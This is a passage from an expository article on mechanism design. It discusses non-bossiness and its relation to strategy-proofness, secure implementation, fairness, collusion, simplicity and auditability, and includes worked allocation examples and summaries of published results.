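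Suppose agents play an equilibrium in which some of them lie. Switching to the truth cannot help any agent, because this is an equilibrium, and it cannot hurt any agent, because the rule is strategy-proof. So given the others' reports, each agent that lies is indifferent between its lie and the truth. The rectangular property requires that the outcome then stay the same when all of them switch to the truth together. Every equilibrium therefore has the same outcome as truth-telling.

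The auction fails this test. If agent 1 alone switches from $0 to $10, it still loses to agent 2's $12, and if agent 2 alone switches from $12 to $7, it still wins for free. But if both switch, agent 1 wins.

Saijo and colleagues split the rectangular property into two parts. The first is a strong version of non-bossiness, which requires that if an agent is equally well off under two reports, the whole outcome is the same under both. The second requires that if no agent would change the whole outcome by switching to the truth alone, the outcome also stays the same when they all switch.

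The second part is needed even for non-bossy rules. Suppose three people choose a point on a line, the rule picks the median of their reported ideal points, and everyone's true ideal is 5. If all three report 2, the rule picks 2, and nobody can change this alone. Their reports are therefore an equilibrium, even though all three prefer 5 to 2.

A much weaker condition is enough if the designer worries only about dominant strategies. An agent may have several dominant strategies that lead to different outcomes. Saijo and colleagues show that this cannot happen under a strategy-proof rule that satisfies "weak non-bossiness". This condition requires that, if two reports by an agent ever lead to different outcomes, the agent is not indifferent between them for at least some reports by the others.

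The second-price auction satisfies weak non-bossiness. Whether agent 2 reports $7 or $3 affects the price for agent 1, but it can also change agent 2's own outcome. If the highest competing report were $5, agent 2 would gain $2 by reporting $7 and nothing by reporting $3. The rule in which agent 1 receives nothing and decides whether agent 2 or agent 3 gets everything violates weak non-bossiness. Every report is a dominant strategy for agent 1 under this rule, so the designer has no reason to expect a truthful report.

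Some useful rules pass the full test. Suppose two people share an office, and each person's loss from discomfort is the square of the difference between the temperature and their ideal. The rule sets the temperature to the average of their reported ideals, and each pays the square of the difference between that temperature and the other's reported ideal. With ideals of 18 and 22 degrees, the temperature is 20, and each has a discomfort loss of 4 and pays 4.

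If the first person reports 16 instead, the temperature falls to 19. Their discomfort falls to 1, but their payment rises to 9, so they lose 10 in total instead of 8. Reporting truthfully is each person's only best choice no matter what the other person reports, so there is only one equilibrium. The rule is also non-bossy, because any change in a report changes the temperature.

This depends on the temperature being continuously adjustable. Saijo and colleagues prove that when the decision is yes or no, such as whether to build a bridge, no rule that always chooses the option with the higher total value can be securely implemented.

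### A laboratory test

Experiments had shown that many people do not report truthfully under strategy-proof rules, including the second-price auction. In *Secure Implementation Experiments*, Cason and colleagues (2006) tested whether additional equilibria might be part of the reason by comparing two strategy-proof rules, one with many Nash equilibria and one with a single equilibrium.

The pivotal rule, which has many equilibria, applies the idea of the second-price auction to a shared yes-or-no decision. It adds up the reported values and says yes if the total is positive. An agent whose report changes the decision pays the loss that this causes the others. Suppose a bridge is worth $5 to agent 1 and −$3 to agent 2, so they should build it. If agent 1 reports $1 and agent 2 reports −$6, they don't build it, and agent 2 pays $1. These reports are an equilibrium because agent 1 could reverse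 the decision only by paying $6 for a benefit of $5, and agent 2 would rather pay $1 than lose $3.

The rule with one equilibrium was the same type as the temperature rule. Participants played in pairs and chose their reports using payoff tables, so they did not have to work out the payment formulas. They played dominant strategies clearly more often under the rule with one equilibrium.

This result supports the concern about multiple equilibria, but it has another possible explanation. Under the temperature rule, every lie reduces the liar's payoff, so participants can notice their mistakes and correct them. Under the pivotal rule, a lie that leaves the decision unchanged does not reduce the liar's payoff. Such lies also produce the pivotal rule's additional equilibria, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

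## Non-bossiness and fairness

Thomson calls a fairness requirement "punctual" if it applies to one allocation at a time and "relational" if it concerns how allocations change. The best-known punctual requirement is no envy, under which no agent prefers another's allotment to its own. A relational requirement may be, for example, that agents who did nothing to cause a change all gain from it or all lose.

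Non-bossiness neither implies no envy nor follows from it. Serial dictatorships are non-bossy, but when all agents rank the objects the same way, the last agent envies all the others. The competitive market described earlier, in which three agents each start with 5 kg of rice and 5 kg of beans, is envy-free but bossy. Nobody envies anybody because all three choose from the same set of affordable bundles, but agent 1 can change the price, and so change the other agents' bundles, while keeping its own bundle the same.

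Since non-bossiness also concerns how allocations change, some relational requirements do imply it.

### Consistency

A rule is consistent if, when some agents leave with their allotments, it gives those who remain the same allotments as before. Like the uniform rule, every consistent rule is non-bossy, because if an agent changes its report but not its allotment, the others face the same problem once it leaves, and so receive the same allotments.

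This argument needs only one agent to leave, but it relies on the rule's choice for a smaller group. Non-bossiness does not restrict how a rule's choices for groups of different sizes are related, so it does not imply consistency. For example, suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 choose in that order when all are present, but agent 3 chooses before agent 2 when only those two are. The rule is a serial dictatorship for each group and hence non-bossy. If all three rank the objects in the order a, b, c, agent 2 gets b. But once agent 1 leaves with a, agent 3 gets b.

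Consistency doesn't prevent unequal treatment either. A serial dictatorship is consistent if every group follows the same overall order.

### Solidarity when preferences change

Under a solidarity requirement that Thomson credits to Moulin (1987), a change in one agent's preferences must leave all the other agents at least as well off as before, or all of them at most as well off. In many models, an efficient rule that meets this requirement is non-bossy.

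Under solidarity and efficiency, if a change in agent $i$'s preferences leaves its own allotment the same, no other agent's welfare changes. Suppose the allocation moves from $x$ to $y$ after such a change. If some other agent gains, solidarity means that no other agent loses. Agent $i$ has the same allotment in both allocations, so $y$ Pareto-dominates $x$ at the original profile, which contradicts the efficiency of $x$. If some other agent loses, solidarity means that no other agent gains, so $x$ Pareto-dominates $y$ at the new profile, which contradicts the efficiency of $y$.

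Whether the allotments can still change depends on the model. If each agent receives one object and ranks the objects strictly, an agent whose welfare is unchanged must receive the same object. Suppose instead that goods are divisible and preferences are strictly convex. If an agent had different but equally good bundles in $x$ and $y$, everybody could receive the average of their two bundles. That agent would gain and nobody would lose, so $x$ would not be efficient. The rule is therefore non-bossy in both models. If some houses are identical, agents can exchange them without affecting welfare, so the argument shows only that nobody else's welfare changes.

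Efficiency matters because a wasteful rule can satisfy solidarity and still be bossy. Suppose agent 1 always gets nothing, and its report decides whether agents 2 and 3 each get half of the rice, or each get a quarter and the rest is thrown away. Agents 2 and 3 always gain or lose together, but agent 1 can change their shares without changing its own.

Serial dictatorships show that the converse is false. Suppose agents 1, 2 and 3 choose in that order, agent 2 ranks the objects a, x, b, and agent 3 ranks them b, x, a.

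| Agent 1 takes | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|
| a | x (second choice) | b (first choice) |
| b | a (first choice) | x (second choice) |

When agent 1's favourite changes from a to b, agent 2 gains and agent 3 loses. Non-bossiness allows this because agent 1's own object has changed. It restricts a rule only when that object stays the same, which is one reason Thomson doubts that its link to solidarity justifies it as an axiom.

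### The reference-bundle rule

Some non-bossy rules can be justified on grounds of fairness. Thomson gives an example for divisible goods that uses an idea of Pazner and Schmeidler (1978). The rule starts from a reference bundle $r$, such as 1 kg of rice and 1 kg of beans, and chooses the efficient allocation in which every agent is indifferent between its own bundle and the same multiple $\lambda r$ of $r$. Everybody is therefore as well off as if they all had $\lambda r$, although the actual bundles suit their different tastes.

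For example, suppose agent 1's utility from x kg of rice and y kg of beans is $2\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$, agent 2's is $\sqrt{x} + 2\sqrt{y}$, and agent 3's is $\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$. The table gives the bundles for two different totals.

| Total (rice, beans) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (70, 70) | (36, 9) | (9, 36) | (25, 25) | 25 |
| (14, 41) | (9, 9) | (1, 16) | (4, 16) | 9 |

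In the first row, agent 1's utility is 2 × 6 + 3 = 15, the same as from 25 kg of each good. An equal split would give each agent only 23⅓ kg of each.

Thomson proves that the rule is non-bossy by comparing the multiples before and after an agent changes its report. Suppose agent i's bundle stays the same while the multiple moves from $\lambda$ to $\lambda'$.

- If $\lambda' > \lambda$, every other agent is better off than before and agent i has the same bundle. The original allocation was therefore inefficient.
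- If $\lambda' < \lambda$, the new allocation is inefficient for the same reason.
- If $\lambda' = \lambda$, every other agent is as well off as before. If any bundles had changed, averaging the two allocations would make somebody better off and nobody worse off, so the allocation must be the same.

This is an instance of the solidarity argument, since a single number determines everyone's welfare. In the competitive market, by contrast, agent 1's report makes agent 2 better off and agent 3 worse off, although the total they share does not change.

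The rule can still produce envy. In the second row of the table, agent 3 has as many beans as agent 2 and more rice, so agent 2 would rather have agent 3's bundle. Agent 2 would also prefer an equal split. Choosing a reference bundle with the same proportions as the total prevents anyone from preferring an equal split, though it may not prevent envy. The equal split is then a multiple of the reference bundle, and an efficient rule cannot leave everybody worse off than an equal split would.

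The rule is also not strategy-proof. Momi's theorem implies that an efficient and strategy-proof rule for at least two divisible goods gives everything to one agent at each profile, whereas this rule gives something to everybody.

### Several objects for each agent

With indivisible objects, strategy-proofness and non-bossiness together can conflict with fairness. In a quota serial dictatorship, agents choose one after another, and each takes all its objects at once, up to a fixed quota. Chernulich and Yenmez prove in *Who Picks First?* that quota serial dictatorships are exactly the rules that assign every object and are neutral, strategy-proof and non-bossy. Pápai (2001) and Hatfield (2009) had proved similar results under other conditions, including efficiency in Hatfield's case.

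Agents report only a ranking of single objects, so the theorem needs a way to compare bundles. One bundle is at least as good as another if each object in the second can be paired with its own object in the first that the agent likes at least as much. An agent that ranks the objects a, b, c, d therefore prefers {a, c} to {b, d}, but {a, d} and {b, c} are not comparable. Under a strategy-proof rule, the bundle an agent gets by reporting truthfully is at least as good as any bundle it could get by lying.

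The proof first shows that the rule works like a sports draft, with turns in a fixed order. As in the proof of Svensson's theorem, neutrality determines who gets the first, second and later objects whenever everyone reports the same ranking. This gives the order of turns, which strategy-proofness and non-bossiness extend to all other profiles.

The remaining step is to show that no agent's turns can be separated by another agent's. An agent whose turns are separated can sometimes gain, as in round-robin picking, by first taking an object that the others want and taking its favourite later.

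Quota serial dictatorships avoid this problem but can be very unequal. Suppose two agents both rank four objects in the order a, b, c, d, and each has a quota of two. Agent 1 gets a and b, and agent 2 gets c and d. The rule violates envy-freeness up to one object, a common fairness standard that requires any envy to disappear when some object is removed from the other agent's bundle. If agent 2 values b more than c and d together, it would envy agent 1 even if a were removed. The picking order 1, 2, 2, 1 would meet the standard by giving a and d to agent 1 and b and c to agent 2.

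Every quota serial dictatorship in which at least two agents receive more than one object violates this standard at some profile. When all agents have the same ranking, any two such agents both prefer every object the earlier one receives to every object the later one receives, and removing a single object does not change this.

### What remains of the conflict without non-bossiness

With two agents, every rule that assigns all the objects is non-bossy, so allowing bossy rules makes no difference. Chernulich and Yenmez show that the conflict persists even under weak strategy-proofness, which rules out only lies that give an agent a bundle it strictly prefers by the comparison above. If each of two agents receives at least two objects, no neutral and weakly strategy-proof rule that assigns every object is envy-free up to one object.

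In the proof for four objects, each agent must get two, since otherwise the larger bundle would still be better than the smaller one even after losing one object. When the agents report the same ranking, one gets the first object, the other gets the second, and they split the last two. Suppose agent 1 gets the first and fourth. By neutrality, it gets the first and fourth whenever the two report the same ranking.

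Now suppose agent 1 truly ranks the objects a, b, c, d and agent 2 ranks them b, c, d, a. If agent 1 copied agent 2's ranking, it would get b and a, the first and fourth objects, which are its two favourites. The rule must therefore give it a and b when it is truthful, which leaves c and d for agent 2. But if agent 2 copied agent 1's ranking, it would get b and c, the second and third objects, which it prefers to c and d. If agent 1 instead gets the first and third objects when the reported rankings are identical, the same argument works with agent 2 ranking the objects b, d, a, c.

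Neutrality is necessary here. Chernulich and Yenmez cite a rule of Amanatidis and colleagues (2017) that divides the four objects into two fixed pairs. Agent 1 picks first from one pair, agent 2 picks first from the other, and each also gets the object the other leaves. The rule is strategy-proof and envy-free up to one object.

With three or more agents, a bossy rule can sometimes avoid the conflict. Suppose there are five objects, and agent 1 receives one while agents 2 and 3 receive two each. Agent 1 gets its favourite. Agent 2 picks before agent 3 from agent 1's second and third choices, and agent 3 picks before agent 2 from agent 1's last two choices.

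| Agent 1 reports | Agent 1 gets | Agent 2 gets | Agent 3 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d, e | a | b, e | c, d |
| a, d, e, b, c | a | d, c | e, b |

The table assumes that agents 2 and 3 both rank the objects a, b, c, d, e. The rule is neutral, strategy-proof and envy-free up to one object, and agent 1 is a boss, but the rule is not efficient. Suppose agent 1 reports the first ranking, agent 2 prefers d and e to b and c, and agent 3's ranking is unchanged. Agent 2 then gets b and e, agent 3 gets c and d, and both would gain from swapping b and d.

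Chernulich and Yenmez leave open whether bossy rules can avoid the conflict when there are three or more agents and each receives at least two objects. They cite a theorem of Caspari (2026) showing that this is impossible for efficient rules that give every agent the same number of objects.

Non-bossiness and strategy-proofness are compatible with a weaker fairness guarantee for agents who receive fewer objects than others. If these agents choose first in a quota serial dictatorship, none of them envies a larger bundle once any one object is removed from it. For example, when two agents share five objects, the agent who receives two chooses both before the other takes the remaining three.

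### Random roles

When each agent receives a single object, lotteries are a common way to treat agents equally. Random serial dictatorship draws an order of the agents uniformly at random and lets them choose in that order. Agents who report the same ranking have the same chance of getting each object, although the final allocation may be as unequal as under any serial dictatorship.

One could instead start from a different rule and draw at random who plays each role in it, such as who owns which object in a hierarchical exchange rule. In *Random Serial Dictatorship*, Bade (2020) proved that if the original rule is efficient, strategy-proof and non-bossy, then at every profile each allocation is exactly as likely as under random serial dictatorship.

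For example, in the rule with a broker described earlier, one agent is the broker of a, which it can trade but not take while others remain, and the other two agents own b and c. Suppose agents 1 and 2 rank the objects a, b, c and agent 3 ranks them b, a, c. There are six ways to assign the roles and six orders for a serial dictatorship.

| Agents 1, 2, 3 get | Orders of choice | Broker of a, owner of b, owner of c |
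|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 1, 3 |
| b, a, c | 2, 1, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| a, c, b | 1, 3, 2 or 3, 1, 2 | 2, 3, 1 or 3, 1, 2 |
| c, a, b | 2, 3, 1 or 3, 2, 1 | 1, 3, 2 or 3, 2, 1 |

Both procedures give each of the first two allocations a probability of 1/6 and each of the last two a probability of 1/3. A broker rule treats its three roles quite differently from a serial dictatorship, but these differences disappear when the roles are assigned at random.

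According to *An Axiomatization of the Random Priority Rule* (2025), Knuth (1996) and Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez (1998) independently found the first result of this kind, for top trading cycles with random initial ownership. Several authors extended it before Bade proved the general theorem.

The theorem also means that assigning roles at random cannot overcome the limitations of random serial dictatorship. If agents may refuse some objects, a rule can leave people without an object unnecessarily. *Size versus truthfulness in the House Allocation problem* (2014) uses Bade's theorem to show that no rule obtained by assigning roles at random can guarantee that, on average, more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the largest possible number of agents get an object they want.

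### Why the theorem needs non-bossiness

With three agents and three objects, the theorem would hold even for bossy rules. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved in 2001 that, in this case, random serial dictatorship is the only lottery rule that is strategy-proof, treats agents with equal rankings equally and never chooses an inefficient allocation. Any efficient and strategy-proof rule has these properties when its roles are assigned at random. For example, the bossy rule in which agent 1's second choice decides who picks next then gives each agent the same chances of getting each object as random serial dictatorship does.

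A bossy rule can do better when there are more agents than objects. Suppose four agents all prefer either of two objects, a and b, to nothing. One winner comes from agents 1 and 2, and the other from agents 3 and 4.

- Agent 2 wins if agent 3 prefers b and agent 4 prefers a. Otherwise, agent 1 wins.
- Agent 4 wins if agent 1 prefers a and agent 2 prefers b. Otherwise, agent 3 wins.

The winner from the first pair picks an object, and the winner from the second pair gets the other one. An agent's own report never affects whether it wins. Agents 3 and 4 can affect which member of the first pair wins, but checking the cases shows that neither can get a better object by lying. The rule is also efficient, because it always gives the same outcome as a serial dictatorship in which the two winners choose first.

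The rule is bossy. When agents 1 and 4 prefer a and agent 2 prefers b, agent 3 gets nothing, but its report determines whether agent 1 or agent 2 wins.

When two agents prefer a and two prefer b, the winners under the bossy rule always have different favourites, so with random roles each agent gets its favourite with probability 1/2. Under random serial dictatorship, an agent gets its favourite with probability 5/12 and its second choice with probability 1/12, because the first two agents in the order sometimes want the same object. The two rules give the same chances at all other profiles. The bossy rule is therefore at least as good for everybody as random serial dictatorship, and sometimes better, without giving anybody a reason to lie.

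### Non-bossiness for lotteries

A lottery rule is non-bossy if no agent can change another agent's chances without changing its own. *Hybrid Mechanisms* (2013) proves that a serial dictatorship with a randomly drawn order is non-bossy in this sense, whatever the probabilities of the different orders.

To see why, suppose an agent swaps two neighbouring objects in its ranking, so that y moves above x. Under each order, the agent either keeps its object or gets y instead of x. Since every change is from x to y, the changes cannot cancel out. If the agent's overall chances of getting each object stay the same, its object must stay the same under every order, and then so must everybody else's.

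Random serial dictatorship is strategy-proof, treats equals equally and never chooses an inefficient allocation. For a long time, it was unknown whether it is the only rule with these three properties for all numbers of agents and objects. Basteck and Ehlers showed in *On constrained efficiency of strategy proof random assignment* (2025) that it is not. Ben Zaquen and Holzman showed in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness* (2026) that it is the only such rule exactly when there are at most three agents, or four agents and four objects.

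They then added further requirements, including non-bossiness. The table shows sizes for which other rules still satisfy all the requirements. One requirement, bounded invariance, means that an agent's ranking of the objects it places below an object h does not affect anybody's chance of getting h. Another, cross monotonicity, means that an agent who moves an object up in its ranking never raises another agent's chance of getting that object.

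| Requirements in addition to efficiency and strategy-proofness | Other rules exist with |
|---|---|
| Agents' and objects' names don't matter, bounded invariance and non-bossiness | m ≥ 6 objects and at least m − 1 agents |
| The same, with cross monotonicity | m ≥ 8 objects and at least m − 1 agents |

The smallest example for the first row has five agents and six objects. It modifies random serial dictatorship only at some profiles where agents 1 to 4 all rank a first and b second but have different third choices. At these profiles, the new rule slightly raises agent 5's chance of getting its second-favorite of the other four objects and lowers its chance of getting its third-favorite by the same amount. Averaging the rule over all ways of renaming the agents and objects removes their special roles.

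The new rule is non-bossy because the adjustments are tiny. With five agents, any change in an agent's chances under random serial dictatorship is at least 1/120, which is too large for the adjustments to cancel. If an agent's chances stay the same under the new rule, they must also stay the same under random serial dictatorship, and so must everyone else's. Ben Zaquen and Holzman show that the adjustments then stay the same too.

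This does not contradict Bade's theorem, which concerns lottery rules built by taking a non-bossy deterministic rule and randomly assigning people to its roles. Requiring only the final probabilities to be non-bossy is a weaker condition, and some lottery rules that satisfy it cannot be built this way.

Non-bossy lottery rules need not be consistent. Han (2016) shows that random serial dictatorship is inconsistent when there are four or more agents. The probabilistic serial rule is both consistent and non-bossy. It treats each object as a cake of size one. All agents eat at the same speed, always from their favourite remaining cake, and the share of an object that an agent eats becomes its chance of getting that object.

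Probabilistic serial also prevents envy. At any moment, each agent is eating its favourite remaining object as fast as the others eat theirs, so it never prefers another agent's chances to its own. The drawback is that an agent can sometimes gain by lying about its preferences.

### Helping the worst-off agent

A leximin rule makes the worst-off agent as well off as possible, then the second worst-off, and so on. Demeulemeester and Pereyra (2026), in *Rawlsian Assignments*, explain why such a rule must be non-bossy in welfare when agents receive lotteries. This means that if an agent changes its report but keeps the same lottery, no other agent's expected utility changes.

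Suppose agent i changes its report and the lotteries move from $x$ to $y$, while agent i's own lottery stays the same. Agent i's utility may depend on the report, but under either report it is the same in $x$ and $y$, so the leximin comparison depends only on the other agents. The leximin rule chose $x$ before the change, so $x$ is at least as good as $y$ for the others by the leximin standard. It chose $y$ after the change, so $y$ is also at least as good as $x$, and the two are equally good. If any agent's expected utility differed between $x$ and $y$, averaging the two would help the worse-off agents and give a better result than either, so every agent's expected utility must be the same in both.

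The lotteries themselves may still change. Suppose agents 2 and 3 share a 2/3 chance of each of three objects, which both value at 2, 1 and 0. Each could have a 1/3 chance of every object, or agent 2 could have chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 and agent 3 chances of 1/2, 0 and 1/2. Each agent's expected utility is 1 in both cases.

The reference-bundle rule follows the same logic. If we measure an agent's welfare by the multiple of the reference bundle that it likes as much as its own bundle, the leximin allocation makes these multiples equal.

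Most rules for assigning objects use agents' rankings rather than their utilities, so it may be unclear whether a rule could be leximin. Non-bossiness provides a test. If an agent can improve another's lottery without changing its own, and the improvement holds for all utilities that fit the other's ranking, the rule is not leximin for any choice of utilities. Demeulemeester and Pereyra find that two egalitarian rules proposed by Duddy (2025) fail this test.

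Their own rule uses only agents' rankings. It first minimises the highest chance that any agent has of getting its last choice, then the second-highest such chance, and so on. It then does the same for the chance of getting one of the last two choices, and continues up the ranking. The rule is efficient, consistent and non-bossy, but it can cause envy and reward agents for lying.

Suppose agent 1 ranks the objects a, b, c, agent 2 ranks them b, a, c, and agent 3 ranks them a, c, b. Agent 3 is the only one who does not rank c last, so agent 3 gets c for certain, agent 1 gets a and agent 2 gets b. Agent 3 envies agent 1. If agent 3 also claims to rank c last, each agent gets c with probability 1/3, and agent 3's chance of getting a rises from 0 to 1/2. If agent 3 values a at 10, c at 2 and b at 0, this raises its expected utility from 2 to about 5.7.

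Demeulemeester and Pereyra applied their rule to the preferences of 408 families in 24 housing cooperatives in Uruguay. Under probabilistic serial, 22 of the cooperatives had at least one family with a chance of getting its least preferred apartment. Under their rule, this was true of only three, though fewer families could expect to get their first choice.

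## Arguments for and against requiring non-bossiness

Authors who require non-bossiness seldom explain why, and some apologise for needing it. Thomson surveyed the reasons they do give and found most of them weak. Sometimes the author wants a stronger property, and non-bossiness captures too little of it. At other times, non-bossiness excludes attractive rules and adds nothing of value. Since the survey was published as a journal article in 2016, other authors have given further reasons, and some of these answer Thomson's objections.

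### Bossy people and power over others

The name "non-bossiness" makes the requirement sound attractive because people dislike being bossed around, but a boss in the standard models, as explained earlier, has no wish to interfere with anyone. If a model did let agents care how well off the others are, Thomson would replace non-bossiness with the version whose conclusion is about the others' welfare instead of their allotments. Even a spiteful agent would not care if someone were moved between two allotments that person finds equally good.

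One can object to bossiness on behalf of the people it affects, whatever the boss wants. Basteck and Lojkine (2026) provide a way to make this objection in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*. They have in mind philosophers such as Elizabeth Anderson and Philip Pettit, who judge institutions by the freedom and power they give people rather than by welfare.

Take a strategy-proof rule and fix everybody's report except agent i's. Agent i's freedom is its menu, the set $M_i$ of allotments it could get by varying its report. Its power over others is the set $M_{-i}$ of combinations of allotments that it could bring about for everybody else:

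$$M_i = \{f_i(R'_i, R_{-i})\}, \qquad M_{-i} = \{f_{-i}(R'_i, R_{-i})\},$$

where $R'_i$ runs through all of agent i's possible reports and $f_{-i}$ lists the other agents' allotments. Basteck and Lojkine prove that if agent i is non-bossy, $M_{-i}$ has no more elements than $M_i$. To see why, sort agent i's reports into groups that give it the same allotment. There are as many groups as elements of $M_i$. By non-bossiness, all the reports in a group also give the others the same allotments, so the others can have at most one outcome per group.

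Under a serial dictatorship with three objects, the agent who chooses first has three options for itself and therefore can bring about at most three outcomes for the others. Under the second-choice rule, where agent 1's second choice decides who picks next, agent 1 also has three options for itself, but it can bring about five outcomes for agents 2 and 3 if they both rank the objects x, b, a. In the 1981 rule of Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein, the boss always receives nothing but can choose between two outcomes for the others. Basteck and Lojkine conclude that a bossy agent has more power over others than freedom.

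Comparing the number of options an agent has for itself with the number it has for others identifies bosses exactly only if no agent can change its own allotment without changing somebody else's. This condition holds when there are as many objects as agents and the rule assigns them all. Otherwise a boss may have fewer options for others than for itself. Suppose agent 1 chooses one of three prizes that nobody else can have, and its second choice among them decides whether agent 2 or agent 3 gets a painting. Agent 1 is a boss, but it has three options for itself and only two for the others.

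A non-bossy rule can also still give an agent a great deal of power over a particular person. Suppose three agents exchange houses under top trading cycles. Agent 2 most prefers agent 1's house, then agent 3's, then its own. Agent 3 most prefers agent 1's house, then agent 2's, then its own.

| Agent 1's favourite | Trades | Agent 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| its own house | agents 2 and 3 trade | agent 3's house |
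| agent 2's house | agents 1 and 2 trade | agent 1's house |
| agent 3's house | agents 1 and 3 trade | its own house |

Agent 1 can therefore determine whether agent 2 gets its first, second or last choice of the three houses. Under a serial dictatorship, no agent can switch another among more than two objects. But a serial dictatorship fixes in advance which agents have the most choice, whereas under top trading cycles each agent can choose any house for some reports by the others. Basteck and Lojkine prove that, with four or more agents, no efficient and group strategy-proof rule has both advantages.

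All the rules in that theorem are non-bossy, so someone who worries about domination must still choose among them on other grounds. Non-bossiness only prevents an agent from changing what others get without changing what it gets itself.

### Collusion and hidden motives

Many authors defend non-bossiness as protection against collusion, in which a boss lies as a favour to another agent. Thomson accepts the concern but thinks it calls for more than non-bossiness. If two agents can agree that one of them will lie, they can also agree that both will, so the rule should be pairwise strategy-proof, meaning that no pair can gain by misreporting together. If one can pay the other, the rule should also be bribe-proof. It should even be efficient for every pair, because two agents who would both gain from a trade can make it after the rule is applied, without lying. If the agents own goods at the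 start, they might also trade beforehand.

Thomson does not extend this reasoning to groups of every size. Larger groups have more trouble finding a profitable plan, agreeing on how to share the gains, and trusting each other to follow the plan.

Non-bossiness has a good justification for rules that assign one object to each agent with strict preferences. A strategy-proof rule of this kind is group strategy-proof exactly when it is non-bossy, and non-bossiness is easier to check than group strategy-proofness because it concerns one agent's report at a time. But this justifies non-bossiness only through the equivalence, and where the equivalence holds, Thomson would rather state group strategy-proofness directly. The equivalence can also fail, as when agents divide several goods at once, and non-bossiness can then exclude rules without stopping pairs of agents from colluding.

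Agents may have hidden secondary goals, which is a reason to require non-bossiness even without collusion. Thomson had described such preferences and objected that no study requiring non-bossiness used them. Paes Leme and colleagues later proved that truth-telling is safe for such agents exactly when a rule is strategy-proof and non-bossy, which answers this objection.

The strength of the argument for requiring non-bossiness depends on what a boss must know to affect others without risking its own outcome. Under the second-choice rule, agent 1's second choice never affects its own object, so a grudge against agent 2 is enough reason to lie. In a second-price auction, a loser who lowers its bid to help the winner gives up the chance to win if the other bids turn out lower than expected. Under deferred acceptance, a doctor who helps others by not applying anywhere gives up any job they might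 have got. When agents have private information, the argument is therefore strong against the second-choice rule but much weaker against second-price auctions and deferred acceptance, which are the bossy rules people use in practice.

### Simplicity

Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein introduced non-bossiness for a different reason. Under many rules for dividing goods, including the competitive market, the outcome depends only on the total amounts available and on each agent's marginal rate, the amount of one good the agent would give up for a little more of another. Under these rules, which they called "first-order", the allocation stays the same if preferences change but everyone's marginal rates at their current bundles do not. They argued that a bossy rule cannot be first-order, so anyone who wants the simplicity of first-order rules must rule out bossy ones.

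Thomson calls this invariance localness and shows that it neither implies non-bossiness nor follows from it. Localness does not restrict what happens when a boss keeps its bundle but its marginal rate changes, as in the competitive market described earlier.

That example needs kinked preferences, but others do not. Suppose agent 1 always gets a third of the rice and a third of the beans. If it would give up more than 1 kg of rice for an extra kilogram of beans at the margin, agent 2 gets two-thirds of the rest and agent 3 gets one-third. Otherwise, their shares are reversed. The rule is bossy because agent 1's preferences affect the others' shares but not its own. It uses only a single marginal rate, so it does not need a kink.

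Conversely, the reference-bundle rule is non-bossy but not local. It makes every agent indifferent between its bundle and the same multiple of a reference bundle, so it depends on comparisons between distant bundles. In the earlier example with 70 kg of each good, agent 1 got 36 kg of rice and 9 kg of beans, which it liked as much as 25 kg of each. Suppose its utility changes from $2\sqrt{x} + \sqrt{y}$ to $x^4y$. At its current bundle, it would still exchange a little rice for the same amount of beans, but it now likes this bundle as much as 27.3 kg of each good. The other agents still like theirs as much as 25 kg of each, so the rule must choose a different allocation.

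Localness is also far more demanding than non-bossiness. Thomson proves that if agents start with their own goods, any efficient, voluntary and local rule must always choose a competitive allocation. If it chose any other allocation, some agent's bundle would be worth less than its original goods at the prices that match everybody's marginal rates. This agent's preferences could then be changed so that it prefers its original goods but has the same marginal rates at its bundle. A local rule would still choose the same allocation, which would leave the agent worse off than with its original goods, so the rule would not be voluntary. Marginal rates do not exist for indivisible objects, so Satterthwaite and Sonnenschein's argument does not apply to most of the problems in which authors now require non-bossiness.

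A different kind of simplicity does follow for indivisible objects. Pycia and Ünver show in *Ordinal Simplicity and Auditability in Discrete Mechanism Design* that every group strategy-proof rule is ordinal, meaning that it uses only how agents rank the alternatives, not how strongly they prefer one to another. To see why when each agent receives one object and has strict preferences, suppose two reports by an agent contain the same ranking but different strengths of preference. If they led to different objects, the agent would gain by always submitting the one that leads to the better object. So a strategy-proof rule gives the agent the same object under both reports, and if the rule is also non-bossy, everyone else gets the same objects too.

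A bossy rule can be strategy-proof and still depend on more than agents' rankings. For example, agent 1 might pick first, with agent 2 picking next only if agent 1 values its favourite at least twice as much as its second choice. The benefit of non-bossiness here is modest, since a designer can ask only for rankings anyway, but the link between non-bossiness and rankings shows that doing so excludes no group strategy-proof rule.

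### Checking the outcome

Pycia and Ünver also connect non-bossiness to checking that an authority has followed its own rule. They call a rule $f$ auditable if, for any two profiles $R$ and $R'$, $f(R) = f(R')$ whenever each agent compares $f(R)$ with $f(R')$ in the same way at both profiles.

An observer can then refute a false announcement by asking each agent only how it compares the announced allocation with the correct one. Agents reveal nothing else about their preferences, and Pycia and Ünver value this privacy.

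Every auditable rule is non-bossy, because a boss can change the allocation without changing anybody's answer to this question.

For strategy-proof rules, the converse is also true. Let agents have strict rankings over objects, and suppose a strategy-proof and non-bossy rule chooses $f(R)$ at R and $a$ at R′, although each agent ranks its objects in the two allocations in the same order at both profiles. Form a third profile in which each agent moves these two objects to the top of its ranking and keeps their order. Going from R to this profile, no object moves from below an agent's object in $f(R)$ to above it, so the rule still chooses $f(R)$ by Maskin monotonicity. By the same argument from R′, the rule chooses $a$ at the third profile. So $a$ and $f(R)$ are the same allocation.

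Without strategy-proofness, a non-bossy rule can fail the test. In plurality voting, the candidate with the most first places wins, and everybody shares the outcome, so the rule is non-bossy. Suppose three voters rank A, B and C first, respectively, and A wins the tie. The voter who ranks B first ranks C second. If this voter had swapped B and C, C would have won, but every voter would still compare A and C the same way. Those comparisons therefore cannot show that an announcement of C is false.

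This argument does not rely on motives or collusion, so it avoids Thomson's main objections. Its weight depends on how hard it is to ask an agent one more question. Under the second-choice rule, the comparisons cannot settle whether agent 2 or agent 3 should get x, but asking agent 1 whether it ranks x above b would. Anyone who can see all the reports can also check the outcome by running the rule again, whether or not the rule is bossy. Auditability is therefore valuable mainly when reports are confidential and each agent will answer only one question. The published 2025 version of Pycia and Ünver's paper concentrates on ordinal rules, and Pycia refers readers to the earlier draft for the results on auditability.

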